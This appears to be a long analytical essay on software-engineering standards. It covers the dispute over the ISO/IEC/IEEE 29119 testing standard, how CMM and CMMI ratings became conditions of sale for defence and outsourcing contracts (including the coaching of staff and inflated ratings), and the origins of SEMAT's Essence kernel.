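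Banks's advice was also expensive to follow. Bolton reported on DevelopSense that members of the international group did six days of unpaid work twice a year, and that ISO did not pay for travel. The meetings he lists between 2008 and 2013 were in Seoul, Hyderabad, Niigata, Mumbai, Seoul again and Wellington. At that rate, an expert who attended throughout those six years would have given up 72 working days, on top of the fares. A consultancy can treat this as marketing or training, but a freelance tester in Europe or North America loses the income. The directives count travel and experts' time among the costs of standards work, and the copy hosted by Metanorma recommends remote participation where possible.

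A national panel would have cost much less, and the critics had had years to join one. Bolton answered that some of them had been busy fighting certification schemes, and that testers should not have to defend their craft in a process that favours "the determined and the well-funded". Others had tried working from the inside. In *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, Kaner (2014) describes experiences with IEEE's software standards going back to 1983. Cem Kaner, a testing expert who also writes on software law, won recognition from IEEE for this work but left around 2010 in protest at a process he thought served a small part of the profession. To block the draft in the example above, his allies would have had to win over eight national bodies. The process was open, as Banks said, but opponents would have needed people, time and coordination in many countries to have much effect.

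### Documents and the cost of reading them

Bolton's first complaint on DevelopSense was about paperwork. The three published parts ran to 64, 68 and 138 pages, and he feared that organisations would spend their time showing compliance instead of looking for faults. In a later DevelopSense post, he wrote that colleagues had counted more than 100 points at which an organisation claiming to comply had to state whether it would follow the text or depart from it. In Bromley and Powell's terms, he was predicting means–ends decoupling.

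In *Signing the ISO 29119 Petition and the Tester's Manifesto* (2014), Fiona Charles, a test manager and consultant, described "test strategy" documents she had seen that complied with earlier standards but contained no strategy. She was open to a testing standard in principle, but wanted one that assessed testers by watching them work, roughly as surgeons qualify. She admitted that testers weren't organised enough to produce one soon.

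Banks said he did not understand the complaint, because any formal testing needs a specification, test cases and recorded results. He also said the standard did not prevent testers from using other methods. The first point is true but doesn't answer Bolton, who objected to excessive documentation, not all documentation. The debate lacked a comparison between projects that used the standard and projects that did not. According to Bolton, Reid had admitted that the working group had no evidence that the standard worked. That is an opponent's account, but the series was new and a trial would have been a large undertaking.

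The two sides nearly agreed about price. Matthew Heusser, a consultant and signatory, reports in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ISO 29119* that he paid $331 for the three parts, about half of what other websites charged, under a licence that forbade him to share them. He expected all five planned parts to cost close to $1,000. Banks called the complaint fair, but said the same was true of other standards and that he would like to see more of them in the public domain. Even the trade magazine Professional Tester, which called the petitioners "book burners", described the prices of standards as extortionate and wanted more open access to drafts. It noted that the group behind one of the older British standards had released a late draft free in 2001. The petition's supporters were thus asking people to oppose a text that few of them could afford to read, while ISO claimed wide agreement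 on it.

### Who stood to earn from it

Critics accused consultants of rent-seeking, saying they had written a long and obscure standard and would now sell help in understanding it. In his reply to the petition, Reid denied that big business had driven the work. He said that the seven editors came from a government department, a charity, two small consultancies, a mid-size consultancy and a university, and that one was semi-retired.

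Bolton compared this list with the editors' public profiles and published the results on DevelopSense. The editor from the charity had been listed until that month under Mindtree, which sold consulting on the standard. Another, listed under a university in Cologne, described himself elsewhere as a managing consultant at the testing company imbus. Reid had not counted himself, and his employer, Testing Solutions Group, advertised help with adopting the standard. By Bolton's count, six of the group's nine core members had ties to consultancies.

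Reid also denied any link with the ISTQB, a board that runs a large certification scheme for testers. He was a former president of the board, and Bolton found that most of the others had connections to it too. One of the editors, Anne Mette Hass, had written that the standard was "based on the ISTQB syllabi" and that, as far as she understood, the board would adopt its definitions over time. Reid may have meant only that the two organisations had no formal agreement, but his reply would have given readers the wrong impression.

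These ties show a possible motive, which is not enough to establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Testing consultancies are also among the few employers with a reason to pay for the travel. Hass replied to Bolton that nobody had set out to harm anyone. Heusser signed the petition but did not accuse anyone of bad intentions. He thought the outcome followed from the circumstances: a junior employee is given a complex, expensive document and can't make sense of it, so the company hires a consultant.

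The critics had businesses too. Bolton and Bach teach an approach called Rapid Software Testing, and buyers who insisted on ISO's methods might have had less use for it. Banks thought the petition served its backers' vested interests. In his FAQ, Bolton answered this kind of suspicion by saying that the standard could be "a gold mine" for him, since he could charge companies to show them how to satisfy it cheaply.

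The test also requires a shift away from the public interest, which is hard to find. The earlier British and IEEE standards were already heavy on documents, and some of the same people had worked in this tradition since 1989. A long-held professional belief in planning and records would explain the text about as well as a plan to sell advice. A shift is also hard to identify because the standard has no stated public purpose to measure it against. The blog post *Reason & Motivations?* (2014) looked for one in the introduction, where ISO's drafting rules allow drafters to explain why they prepared a standard. The first candidate it found was the series' aim of defining an internationally agreed set of standards for software testing, which is circular.

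### How a voluntary standard can bind

Supporters answered most of these complaints by saying that nobody had to use the standard. Reid (2013), in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards*, told an audience that standards are guidelines and "not compulsory unless mandated by an individual or an organization". Banks noted that the older standards had never been mandatory.

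Reid's qualification was what worried the critics. Christie expected buyers and their lawyers to write the standard into contracts, so that companies that would otherwise have ignored it would have to comply to win work. Bloor, an IT research firm that took neither side, saw the same risk in *A storm about testing* (2014) and expected suppliers to bear the cost of certification. It also thought that testing needed more rigour, and that the protesters, who already took a professional approach, probably needed a standard least.

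Kaner explained how a court might come to rely on the standard. Suppose a consultant gives bad advice on testing, the client releases faulty software and customers lose money. The client sues for malpractice, and the court has to decide whether this kind of work counts as professional and whether the consultant met the profession's ordinary expectations. On the second question, a comprehensive ISO standard would be persuasive evidence of what competent testers do. A consultant who had departed from it would have to convince a judge or jury that ISO's experts were wrong. Kaner thought that American courts probably would not hold testers liable for malpractice, but that private arbitrators were less predictable.

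The critics cited no contract or judgment that had depended on the new standard, which was about a year old. One reader of Bolton's FAQ wrote that in 16 years no auditor or customer had asked him about ISO/IEC 12207 or similar standards. Bolton asked how much of that time the reader had spent in banks, government or pharmaceutical companies, where standards matter more. Both may be right about the places they knew. The American defence department had already shown with CMM ratings that a large buyer can turn voluntary guidance into a practical requirement, but most standards never have such a buyer.

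### After the petition

ISO did not withdraw the standard. It published a fourth part, on test techniques, in 2015 and a fifth, on writing tests with keywords, in 2016. National bodies later reviewed the part on test processes and agreed to keep it. The working group then proposed to simplify one of the processes in that part, clarify the text and correct minor mistakes, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC/IEEE NP 29119-2 Software and systems engineering*. The proposal does not mention the critics, though a simpler process was in line with what they had wanted. New editions of the first four parts appeared in 2021 and 2022, and the group kept its basic approach.

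The series has also spread to new subjects. *About ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119* (Banks) records that in 2018 the parent committee approved work on guidance for agile projects, cars, games and biometric systems. The same list includes Part 11, on testing AI-based systems, which came out in 2020 as a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements. In July 2026, ISO (2026) listed a proposal for a Part 16, which would define software testing concepts and how they relate.

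Much less is known about how many organisations use any part of the standard. The working group's proposal for the revision described the part on test processes as "widely used in industry", but it gave no figures, and the group was seeking approval to continue its own project. The growing number of parts does not show demand either, since a working group can keep proposing new ones as long as enough national bodies support it. In Britain, where much of the text originated, BSI disbanded its separate panel on software testing in April 2025 and now refers visitors to the parent committee, according to BSI's *IST/15/-/26*. Without an independent count of users, or of contracts that require compliance, it is hard to tell whether Christie's warning came true or whether most testers were able to ignore the standard, as most developers ignored UML.

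## How buyers made CMM and CMMI ratings a condition of sale

The US Department of Defense funded the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) and judged bidders by their CMM ratings. In 1999, it set level 3 out of 5 as its goal for every contractor writing software for its biggest programmes. Private companies later relied on the ratings too, especially when choosing among unfamiliar suppliers in India.

### A method for choosing contractors

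Druffel (2017) writes in *A Technical History of the SEI* that in 1984 the department's software problems prompted the founding of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre run by Carnegie Mellon University under a defence contract. Two years later the Air Force was unhappy with the institute's work. Watts Humphrey, who had just arrived from IBM, recalls in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19* that the Air Force sent the institute a list of ten things to do, with help in buying software at the top.

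Air Force staff and their advisers told Humphrey about a study of 17 large software contracts. All had run late, by an average of about 75 percent, so a project planned for four years would have taken seven. When he asked how they had picked the 17, he learned that these were all of their large systems. Humphrey answered that they didn't have "a selection problem", because everybody was failing and there was no good contractor to pick.

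Humphrey proposed to identify the practices shared by people who did good software work. Buyers could look for these practices in a bidder, and contractors could adopt them. He wanted evidence that a practice went with good performance before adding it to the list, but he admits that hardly anyone had much. Most of the evidence he used came from his own experience with OS/360, an IBM operating system.

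Humphrey had also set up assessments inside IBM. The staff of the first laboratory he approached rejected the idea until he promised that nobody else would see the findings. A contractor assessed by its customer can't get that promise and has good reason to hide its weaknesses.

### The five levels

The first version of the method appeared in September 1987. Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987), in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, described five levels of maturity:

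- **Level 1, initial.** An organisation does not have to do anything to be here. Its procedures are ill-defined, and it may have serious trouble with costs and schedules.
- **Level 2, repeatable.** Managers use standard methods to estimate costs, draw up schedules and control changes to the requirements and the code, so they can repeat what worked before.
- **Level 3, defined.** The organisation has a documented development process that every project uses. Staff review designs and code, programmers and review leaders receive training, and a group of specialists looks after the process itself.
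- **Level 4, managed.** The organisation measures its process and bases decisions on the data. For example, it predicts how many errors a design will contain and compares the prediction with the result.
- **Level 5, optimised.** Staff analyse what causes errors and change the process to prevent them.

Humphrey and colleagues assumed that the quality of software stems "in large part" from the quality of the process that creates it. If that is wrong, or true only for some kinds of software, a company can honestly earn higher ratings without improving its products.

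### How a few answers could change a rating

Assessors determined a project's level from 85 yes/no questions, with the more important ones marked by an asterisk. Level 2 had 33 questions, 12 of them starred. To reach it, a project needed a yes on at least 80 percent of the 33 questions and at least 90 percent of the starred ones, which meant at least 27 yeses, including at least 11 on starred questions.

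Suppose project A has no formal procedure for estimating the size of its software and keeps no record of how that size changes. The questions about these two practices are both starred, and the project answers yes to all the others.

Project B does keep the record, but it has no procedure for estimating size either. It also has no coding standards, no training for new managers and no way to ensure that designers understand the requirements. It does not track fault reports until they are resolved or routinely rerun old tests after changing the code. The questions about these last five practices are not starred.

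| | Yes, out of 33 | Yes, out of 12 starred | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 31 (94%) | 10 (83%) | 1 |
| Project B | 27 (82%) | 11 (92%) | 2 |
| Project B with one more unstarred no | 26 (79%) | 11 (92%) | 1 |

Project B gets the higher rating, although many customers would prefer to buy from A. Project A could reach level 2 by recording the size of its software, and B could drop to level 1 by cancelling its regular customer meetings.

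For higher levels, assessors pooled the new questions with those from the levels below. Level 3 added 32 questions, for a total of 65, and a project had to answer yes to 52 of them. A project with a perfect score at level 2 therefore needed only 19 yes answers to the new questions, provided it also met the 90 percent rule for starred questions. Under the rules as written, a project could reach level 5 while answering no to all four level 5 questions. If it answered yes to the other 81, it would score 95 percent overall and 36 out of 40, exactly 90 percent, on the starred questions. Assessors then rated the whole organisation by averaging the levels of several projects, chosen in agreement with the contractor.

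Humphrey and colleagues acknowledged that they had "arbitrarily established" the thresholds to promote consistency and that the numerical score was relatively simplistic. They also wanted trained assessors to spend at least three working days with each bidder, ask for documents that supported its answers, and pass the results on as one piece of information among several. A good team of assessors would probably have noticed what was wrong with project B.

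Bollinger and McGowan (1991), in *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, examined the statistical reliability of the maturity grades and concluded that the system was too badly flawed to be worth repairing and that the Defense Department should abandon it. Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, replied in the same issue of the journal that the institute told evaluators not to base contract award recommendations on the grades. This corrects a misunderstanding of the institute's intentions, but the buyer still received a number, and the instruction does little to stop an official from using it as a simple way to rule out bidders.

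Bollinger and McGowan (2009) returned to the subject in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, calling the 85 answers "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could keep a company from bidding on federal contracts. By then they viewed the later model, CMMI, more favorably, considering it the best available requirement for truly important software, though never sufficient by itself.

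### From guidance to a requirement

In *A Mature View of the CMM*, Bill Curtis, who helped write the CMM, traces it to Humphrey's attempts to understand why some IBM projects succeeded. He denies that it began as a way to evaluate bidders and says that the Air Force's request gave the framework a second use. The ideas did come from IBM, but the 1987 document was written for defence buyers, with internal improvement as an alternative use.

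In 1991 the institute replaced the questionnaire with a detailed model of good practice. Curtis reports that more than 500 software professionals reviewed each new version, over 200 people spent two days reworking the text at a workshop in April 1992, and a board of 14 senior professionals approved revisions. This consultation was wider than UML's, although the people with time for it were probably those who already believed in managed processes.

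The Air Force first applied the model to itself, setting a goal in 1991 for its own software organisations to reach level 3 by 1998, according to Route Fifty's *AF gets top CMM rating* (1998). In October 1999, Jacques Gansler, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, set a general rule for contractors in a memo that ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) reprints in full. Any contractor writing software for one of the Defense Department's largest programmes had to undergo an evaluation. The goal was "at a minimum" full compliance with level 3, or the equivalent in another approved method. A bidder that fell short could win only with a detailed plan for removing its deficiencies.

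Gansler specified that evaluators should look at the business unit that would do the work, but companies still used their best unit to sell the others. Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002) reports remarks by Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official, who said that virtually every large defence contractor had at least one organisation at level 4 or above, while less mature organisations were still writing most of the department's software. He explained that programme managers did not insist otherwise and that the rule did not cover typical information technology projects of around $100 million. By then Mosemann was a vice president at a contractor whose subsidiary claimed level 5, so stricter demands might have suited his employer.

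The department-wide rule lasted only three years, ending in October 2002 when the department cancelled the regulation that contained it. In *Using CMMI with Defense Acquisition*, Jarzombek (2002), who was responsible for software policy, told an industry audience that the department did not want to require a specific model and that officials could consider bidders regardless of their appraisal results. He also called the department a key sponsor of CMMI and said that industry had embraced the ratings.

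Buyers kept demanding ratings after the rule ended. According to *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an investigation for the magazine CIO, many civilian agencies insisted on at least level 3 by 2004. Companies that sent programming work abroad had begun using level 5 to shorten their lists of suppliers. The head of computing at Guardian Life Insurance told Koch that level 5 had once set a supplier apart but was now "a condition of getting into the game".

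Many suppliers responded. Only one software organisation had reached level 5 in 1993, and in 1998 Route Fifty could name four companies and one Air Force unit that had. By 2002, 86 organisations said they had reached level 5. Of the 13 that Route Fifty listed as examples, five held the rating for work in India. Some of the growth must reflect real effort, because the number of rated organisations had grown from 156 to 1,638 over the same nine years, and many had worked on their processes for most of that time.

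### Who rated the companies, and who paid

Under the 1987 method, the buyer sent one team to every bidder. This gave the buyer control and made the results comparable, but it was expensive for both sides. Gansler encouraged officials to reuse evaluations up to two years old. Companies increasingly arranged their own appraisals and showed the results to many customers.

The institute trained and authorised the people who led these appraisals, about 220 by 2004. The company under appraisal chose its lead appraiser, who could be an authorised member of its own staff, and paid, typically about $100,000. The rest of the team, usually three to seven people, came from inside the company. They spent one to three weeks interviewing colleagues and looking for evidence that projects followed the model. One appraiser told Koch that these employees had conflicting objectives, since they were supposed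 to be impartial while their employer wanted a particular level.

Including employees in appraisals made sense because they know where to find the evidence and will have to fix whatever problems turn up. A company that only wants to improve gains nothing by fooling itself, but the arrangement became risky once buyers used the same appraisals to decide who could bid.

In *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, O'Connell (2000) found that contractors distorted results by coaching their staff, offering unsuitable projects as samples and giving deliberately vague answers. David Constant, an appraiser, told Koch about a company where managers had coached all the developers. Constant stopped the interviews and began choosing interviewees without warning. The developers turned out to be good enough to earn the rating without coaching.

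Some appraisers sold ratings outright, but it is harder to measure how many. One appraiser, whom Koch does not name, recalled meeting an executive about ten years earlier whose company was plainly at level 1. The executive asked her, "How much for a Level 2?" She walked out, but a second appraiser stayed, and the company got its rating. Another appraiser described consultancies in China that promised clients a level and expected him to deliver it. The institute acknowledged one recent case in which it had revoked a licence over an improper level 4 rating.

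Exaggeration was legal and seems to have been much more common. An appraisal team usually looked at 10 to 30 percent of a company's projects. An official at the institute told Koch that nobody would claim a level for an entire organisation, but Koch searched a news database and quickly found four companies, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar, that claimed "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining which projects an appraiser had seen.

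The companies argued that if the sampled projects followed the organisation's process well, the others should too, because an organisation at level 3 or above must have one central process. But some Indian suppliers were adding 50 or 60 developers a week, which almost certainly changed how they worked. CMM ratings also had no expiry date, so a company could keep advertising level 5 after most of the people and procedures behind the rating had changed.

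Customers could have asked for proof, but few did. The chief executive of ICICI Infotech, an Indian supplier that claimed level 5, estimated that fewer than 10 percent of his customers wanted any. The institute did not provide proof either. It received appraisers' results but kept them confidential, and its spokesman told Route Fifty that a federally funded centre had to avoid seeming to certify what a company chose to publish. It would confirm only that an authorised appraiser had led the work.

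### Bach's attack and Curtis's reply

James Bach wrote his best-known criticism of the CMM, *The Immaturity of CMM* (Bach, 1994), while he was a process specialist at Borland, which made software for personal computers. Bach, who would attack ISO's testing standard 20 years later, accepted that the CMM might suit the evaluation of government contractors but objected to its use as a general guide to good software development. Curtis, who worked at both the institute and the company TeraQuest Metrics, replied and complained that Bach had not studied the model's detailed practices, which Bach had already acknowledged.

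Bach first objected that the CMM had no formal theory behind it. It rested on the experience of "very knowledgeable people", and other knowledgeable people could produce a different model with an equally good claim. Curtis answered that the CMM applied quality management principles from manufacturing, above all that nobody can improve a process they can't repeat. A golf instructor has to get a beginner to swing the same way twice before correcting the swing. This is a reasonable argument for some order in a project, but it does not show that the order should have five stages, or that reviews belong at level 3 and error prevention at level 5.

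They also disagreed about evidence. Bach thought the success stories might only show what people can achieve when they work together on anything. Nobody had compared the CMM with another model under controlled conditions, and he noticed a "curious lack of data" on failures. Curtis pointed to a growing number of case studies and joked that few companies would volunteer for placebo improvements. He agreed that many organisations had gained nothing lasting from an assessment, but blamed poor execution or weak support from executives. He may often have been right, but case studies can't show whether the model works if successes are credited to it and failures are blamed on the people who used it. Larger statistical comparisons came later.

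Bach charged that the CMM treated people as unreliable and expected procedures to make up for mediocre staff. He compared software problems to chess, in which no list of steps will make an ordinary person play well. Curtis showed that this was unfair to Humphrey, who had written that attracting the best people was vital. Curtis explained that the model dealt with coordination because talented people often fail as a group when their plans and changes don't fit together. He conceded that it lacked many of the practices needed to attract and keep such people, and said the institute was preparing a separate model for that.

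Bach also predicted that formal rules would produce two processes, an oversimplified one for show and a richer one that staff would have to practise "undercover". Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Curtis replied that projects could adapt the standard process to their needs, and that engineers at Hughes Aircraft had come to take pride in their process.

Bach considered successful companies his most powerful evidence. Microsoft, Apple, Borland and others rarely managed their requirements as formally as level 2 demanded, so the CMM would have put them at level 1 beside the worst failures. IBM scored well but had mishandled an air traffic control system for the Federal Aviation Administration. Curtis answered that most of the personal computer software companies of 1983 and 1984 no longer existed, and that the survivors were notorious for late and faulty products but got away with it because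 their competitors were no better. He added that the CMM was not designed for research laboratories or start-ups.

Neither man's examples settle this. Bach named winners, Curtis counted losers, and neither knew whether the two groups had worked differently. Profit is also a poor measure of reliability, which matters more in a missile than in a word processor. The IBM case is more useful. Curtis reported that IBM officials had admitted to bypassing many of their standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. If so, the failure shows that the customer could not tell from a high rating whether IBM would use its processes under pressure, though it does not show that the processes were bad.

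Bach and Curtis agreed most closely on the danger of pursuing a level for its own sake. Bach called this "level envy" and thought the model's structure made it almost inevitable. Curtis had heard executives chanting "Level 5 by 1995!" In his account, improvement teams then worked on getting a yes to particular questions; everyone at the next assessment had a stake in the rating and no interest in finding problems, so the assessment became an audit with prepared answers. Curtis saw this as a misuse of the model, against the institute's advice. But customers rewarded companies for their level, which gave executives a sound commercial reason to ignore that advice.

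### CMMI and its present owner

The institute had produced separate models for software, systems engineering and other work, and it combined several of them in Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). Version 1.1 came out in January 2002, according to CrossTalk (2002), a defence software journal. The institute planned to retire the original CMM by the end of 2005.

CMMI came with tighter checks. The institute reviewed every appraisal for irregularities, and each lead appraiser had to file a statement of which projects and parts of the organisation the team had examined. The company did not have to make this statement public. The Defense Department also backed a scheme for registering appraisals in which the lead appraiser was independent of the company and government staff sat on the team. But Jarzombek noted that registration did not certify the level or guarantee performance.

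CMMI later passed to a separate organisation, the CMMI Institute. ISACA, a professional association with more than 165,000 members in information technology and related fields, bought the institute in 2016. Version 3.0, which ISACA released in 2023, covers eight areas, including security, safety, data and the management of people, so the model has spread well beyond software. Ratings now expire after two or three years, depending on the type of appraisal, and companies may publish them on ISACA's website.

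The ratings are still widely used. ISACA counts nearly 14,000 organisations appraised between 2019 and 2023. It gives buyers sample contract wording, such as a requirement that the supplier reach level 3 by the time the contract is awarded, and advises them to ask for the appraisal's disclosure statement. It also warns them to check that the rating belongs to the division doing the work and not to an unrelated part of the company, a problem Mosemann complained about in 2002.

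ISACA also reports that organisations met 86 percent of their improvement objectives, which appraisal teams confirmed. The organisations set these objectives themselves, and ISACA gives no comparison with organisations that did not use CMMI. Its figures for government demand are also hard to interpret, because it values federal contracts with CMMI requirements at "over $378M" and then at $1.7 trillion over their full life.

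### Who gained

Large contractors could meet the requirement more easily. Moving from level 1 to level 5 took seven years on average, and building the necessary procedures cost many times more than the appraisal. A large company could spread this cost over many contracts, or raise one division to a high level and advertise that rating. Koch thought a small company or start-up might find it less risky to invent a rating than to turn away business for years while it earned one.

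The origins of the rule don't fit Stigler's theory well, although it looks like the barrier to entry he expected industries to seek. The Air Force asked for the method because its projects were years late, and Gansler's memo burdened the contractors it affected. None of the critics accused contractors of lobbying for level 3. The rule also had a plausible public purpose, since a supplier that can't estimate costs or control changes is a danger to a weapons programme. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, evidence of industry intent is missing at the drafting stage. The evidence is much stronger at the checking stage, where companies coached staff, picked favourable samples and overstated the results.

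Consultants and appraisers gained from every new customer who asked for a rating. Much of what they sold was useful, and Koch reported that experts on software development did not doubt the model's value to companies that really adopted it. Income from flattering or needless appraisals was closer to a rent. The institute gained influence and a reason for continued funding, while leaving responsibility for the accuracy of claims to others. When Koch asked why the institute did not police those claims, Humphrey defended its position, saying that policing "wouldn't excuse anyone from doing their homework".

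Ratings helped buyers choose between suppliers they could not judge themselves, and gave them something to point to if a project went wrong. Mosemann described defence offices that could "barely spell the word 'software'" supervising contractors at level 3 or 4. Presson (2004), in *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO*, mostly blamed customers who demanded a level without understanding what it meant. Those customers also suffered much of the harm. Rick Harris, who managed software development at General Motors' OnStar division, hired a level 5 supplier and found that one of its managers did not know how to write a test plan, so Harris's own staff had to teach him.

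## SEMAT and Essence, a standard nobody had to use

SEMAT began as a campaign to rebuild the whole discipline of software engineering. In 2014, OMG adopted Essence, SEMAT's vocabulary for describing development methods. Essence had well-known backers and was free to download, but no law, auditor or large buyer required it, whereas the Defense Department had required CMM ratings.

### The call to start again

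SEMAT's founders were Ivar Jacobson, one of UML's three original authors; Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist; and Richard Soley, OMG's chairman. In *The SEMAT Initiative* (2009), they announced that they had been "quietly planning a revolution". In their vision statement of February 2010, *Software Engineering Method and Theory*, they wrote that software developers followed fads, as if they worked in fashion, and had no widely accepted theory, hardly any credible experiments, and a huge number of methods with artificially magnified differences. They also thought academic research and industrial practice had drifted apart.

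The founders wanted to identify a "kernel" of things that every software project has. A practice is a single repeatable technique, such as programming in pairs, and a method is a combination of practices. In *Semat*, a plan for the three years to early 2014, Jacobson, Huang and colleagues guessed that the world had more than 100,000 methods, because nearly every team has its own, but that the literature described only a couple of hundred practices. If authors described their practices in the same terms, teams could compare them and combine the ones they liked without adopting a whole method from one author.

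Jacobson had been one of those authors. In InfoQ's *Escaping Method Prison*, he and a co-author write that the adoption of UML "basically killed" every method except the Unified Process, which he had helped to create. They call this a sad step because the other methods contained valuable practices. Wirfs-Brock had made the same complaint about her own method. The complaint carries some weight coming from Jacobson because he was criticising his own success, although by then his company, Ivar Jacobson International, was promoting the remedy.

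By November 2010, SEMAT had 35 individual signatories, 12 corporate and academic signatories, and 1,368 other supporters, according to *Views of the SEMAT Initiative (Software Engineering Methods and Theory)*, by Franklin, Hilliker and colleagues (2010). *SEMAT*, by Liebhart (2013), lists among the signatories Barry Boehm, known for his work on estimating software costs, and Erich Gamma, co-author of a standard book on object-oriented design. Bill Curtis, who had defended the CMM against Bach, also signed. Watts Humphrey thought SEMAT's first meeting, in Zurich in March 2010, might prove as historic as the 1968 NATO conference that made "software engineering" a common term.

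The founders said openly that they wanted famous names because they considered them essential to the project's visibility, "in particular with large companies". But the signatories had endorsed a list of complaints and goals, since there was no standard yet to judge. Smiley, in *SEMAT and diversity*, also doubted that the people at the Zurich workshop represented the profession, because they differed in their views on method but not in many other ways that mattered.

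### What is in Essence

The kernel has seven main elements, which SEMAT calls alphas. Two concern the customer (opportunity and stakeholders), two concern the product (requirements and software system), and three concern the project (team, work and way of working). Each alpha has five or six states, 41 in all, and each state has a checklist. The kernel also has 15 "activity spaces", such as testing the system, and six competencies, such as analysis and leadership. Jacobson's group printed the states on pocket-sized cards.

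Suppose three programmers are building a court-booking website for a tennis club. The requirements might pass through their six states like this:

1. Conceived: the club's committee agrees that it wants a booking site and will pay for one.
2. Bounded: the committee and the programmers settle what the site is for. Members will book and cancel courts on it, but they won't pay their subscriptions there.
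3. Coherent: they write the requirements down and resolve a conflict between the coach, who wants to reserve courts a month ahead, and members who want every court kept open until the week before.
4. Acceptable: the committee agrees that the list describes a site it would be happy with.
5. Addressed: booking and cancelling work, though the site doesn't send reminders yet.
6. Fulfilled: the reminders work, and the committee has nothing left to ask for.

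*A New Software Engineering* (Jacobson and Seidewitz, 2014) reproduces the card for "addressed", which has two checks. The programmers must have implemented enough of the requirements for the system to be acceptable, and the stakeholders must agree that it is worth putting into operation. If the committee says the site is useless without reminders, the requirements stay in the "acceptable" state, however much code the programmers have written.

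The team can also compare alphas. If the software can already be demonstrated while the requirements are only "conceived", the programmers are building something before anyone has agreed on its purpose. If the committee's representative rarely answers questions, the stakeholders haven't reached the "involved" state. Essence helps the team notice such problems, but the solutions have to come from the practices the team chooses.

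Essence also includes a language for writing those practices down. InfoQ gives the example of user stories, short notes on cards about what a user wants. A user story belongs to the requirements alpha and moves from "identified" to "ready for development" to "done". The practice covers two of the 15 activity spaces (understanding the requirements and testing the system). A team that adopts only user stories can see that it has no agreed approach to the other 13, including deployment.

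Under version 1.2 of OMG's *Essence* (2018), only tools and written descriptions of practices can conform to the standard. A description can reach one of three levels, depending on how fully its author has written it, not on whether the practice is any good. Companies and projects can't conform, so they have no Essence rating to advertise and appraisers have none to sell. In their vision statement, the founders had asked for a way to tell whether a project that claimed to use a practice was "just paying lip service to it". Such a check would have addressed the gap between policy and practice, but the conformance rules don't include one.

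### From Jacobson's company to OMG

According to InfoQ, Jacobson's company began the work in 2006, three years before SEMAT existed. Jacobson, Huang and colleagues pointed to a kernel document on the company's own server as evidence that the goal was realistic. From March 2010, about 20 SEMAT volunteers developed a candidate kernel, and in 2011 SEMAT moved the work to OMG.

Jacobson, Huang and colleagues expected the move to guarantee a fair and open selection. Any team of OMG members could answer the request for proposals, but the members who drafted it had followed SEMAT's vision statement, and SEMAT's volunteers already had a candidate. This gave SEMAT a bigger head start than Rational had with UML, because Rational had not supplied the vision behind the request. OMG's chairman had also co-founded SEMAT. This doesn't show that he influenced the members' votes, but OMG would have looked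 more impartial if he had not helped to launch one of the candidates.

Five organisations submitted the specification: Fujitsu, Ivar Jacobson International, Model Driven Solutions, the tool vendor Softeam (which had also submitted a proposal in the UML contest) and the National Autonomous University of Mexico. The specification lists another 19 supporters, among them universities, research institutes and small consultancies. Jacobson guided the submission, and Ed Seidewitz, who worked for Jacobson's company, later chaired the group that revised the standard. Ten organisations besides OMG hold copyright in the text, but only the notices for Jacobson's company and Model Driven Solutions run to 2018. The other eight stop at 2015, which suggests that few of the original contributors were still active.

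Jacobson's company stood to gain if customers wanted help with Essence, and it had the most material ready to offer them. Its influence on the draft is not surprising, because it had done much of the early work, and a firm that spends years on a kernel tends to know it better than volunteers who join later.

### The standard OMG already had

OMG already had a standard for describing development processes, called SPEM. The Eclipse Process Framework (EPF), an open-source project, had built on it. Bruce MacIsaac, in *SEMAT OMG RFP, EPF response?*, a message to the project's mailing list, protested that the new proposal ignored both. He answered SEMAT's reasons one by one:

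- SPEM did not guide teams while they worked. MacIsaac replied that the request barely explained what guidance it wanted, and that this could be a natural extension to SPEM.
- SPEM did not treat practices as building blocks. He agreed, but thought an update could fix this. EPF and SEMAT had each added practices in similar but not identical ways, which was the kind of divergence OMG was supposed to prevent.
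- SPEM's use of UML might make it too complex. He welcomed simplification, but saw no sense in starting again with something unconnected.
- SPEM had no kernel of essential elements. EPF had already published one, and he proposed reconciling it with SEMAT's and adding the result to SPEM.

MacIsaac was not neutral either, since he managed the content of Rational Method Composer, a commercial tool that supported EPF's kernel. Rational, by then part of IBM, had become the incumbent that Jacobson, its former star author, was challenging. A subscriber named John, who had worked with Jacobson's company, replied that the company was "the driving force behind this proposal".

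OMG went ahead with a separate standard. The acknowledgments in the final text include MacIsaac among many others who gave feedback, and an annex compares SPEM with Essence and explains how to convert material from one to the other by hand. This helped existing users, but they would have to do the conversion themselves. MacIsaac's argument for a single standard was sound if the two kernels could be merged, but SEMAT also had a reasonable case for something simpler that developers, and not only process specialists, would read.

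### Objections to the premise and the evidence

Some critics thought the project impossible. *Martin Fowler, Alistair Cockburn, and Optimism* (2010) quotes Fowler on why he had stayed out of an effort to define a common process. The post doesn't name SEMAT, but the timing and description fit. Fowler credited Cockburn, a consultant and co-author of the Agile Manifesto, with the argument that the effort was doomed because people are the central element in software development and are "non-linear and unpredictable".

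The founders had already said they didn't want a single method, and Essence doesn't prescribe what a team should do next. This addresses an objection to a common process, but not the doubt that a checklist can capture how well a team is working.

Cockburn appears to have signed up and then left. In *Why I signed up for SEMAT* (2010), Steve Cook, who had fought for a simpler UML, wrote that he had joined after SEMAT dropped its revolutionary language. A commenter who signed as "Alistair", almost certainly Cockburn, replied that he had quit after the Zurich meeting because the project was "all spin, no content", and that he considered the formal specification of processes a dead end. Cook answered that SEMAT should be judged by whether it offered practitioners tangible value, and that he was willing to wait and see.

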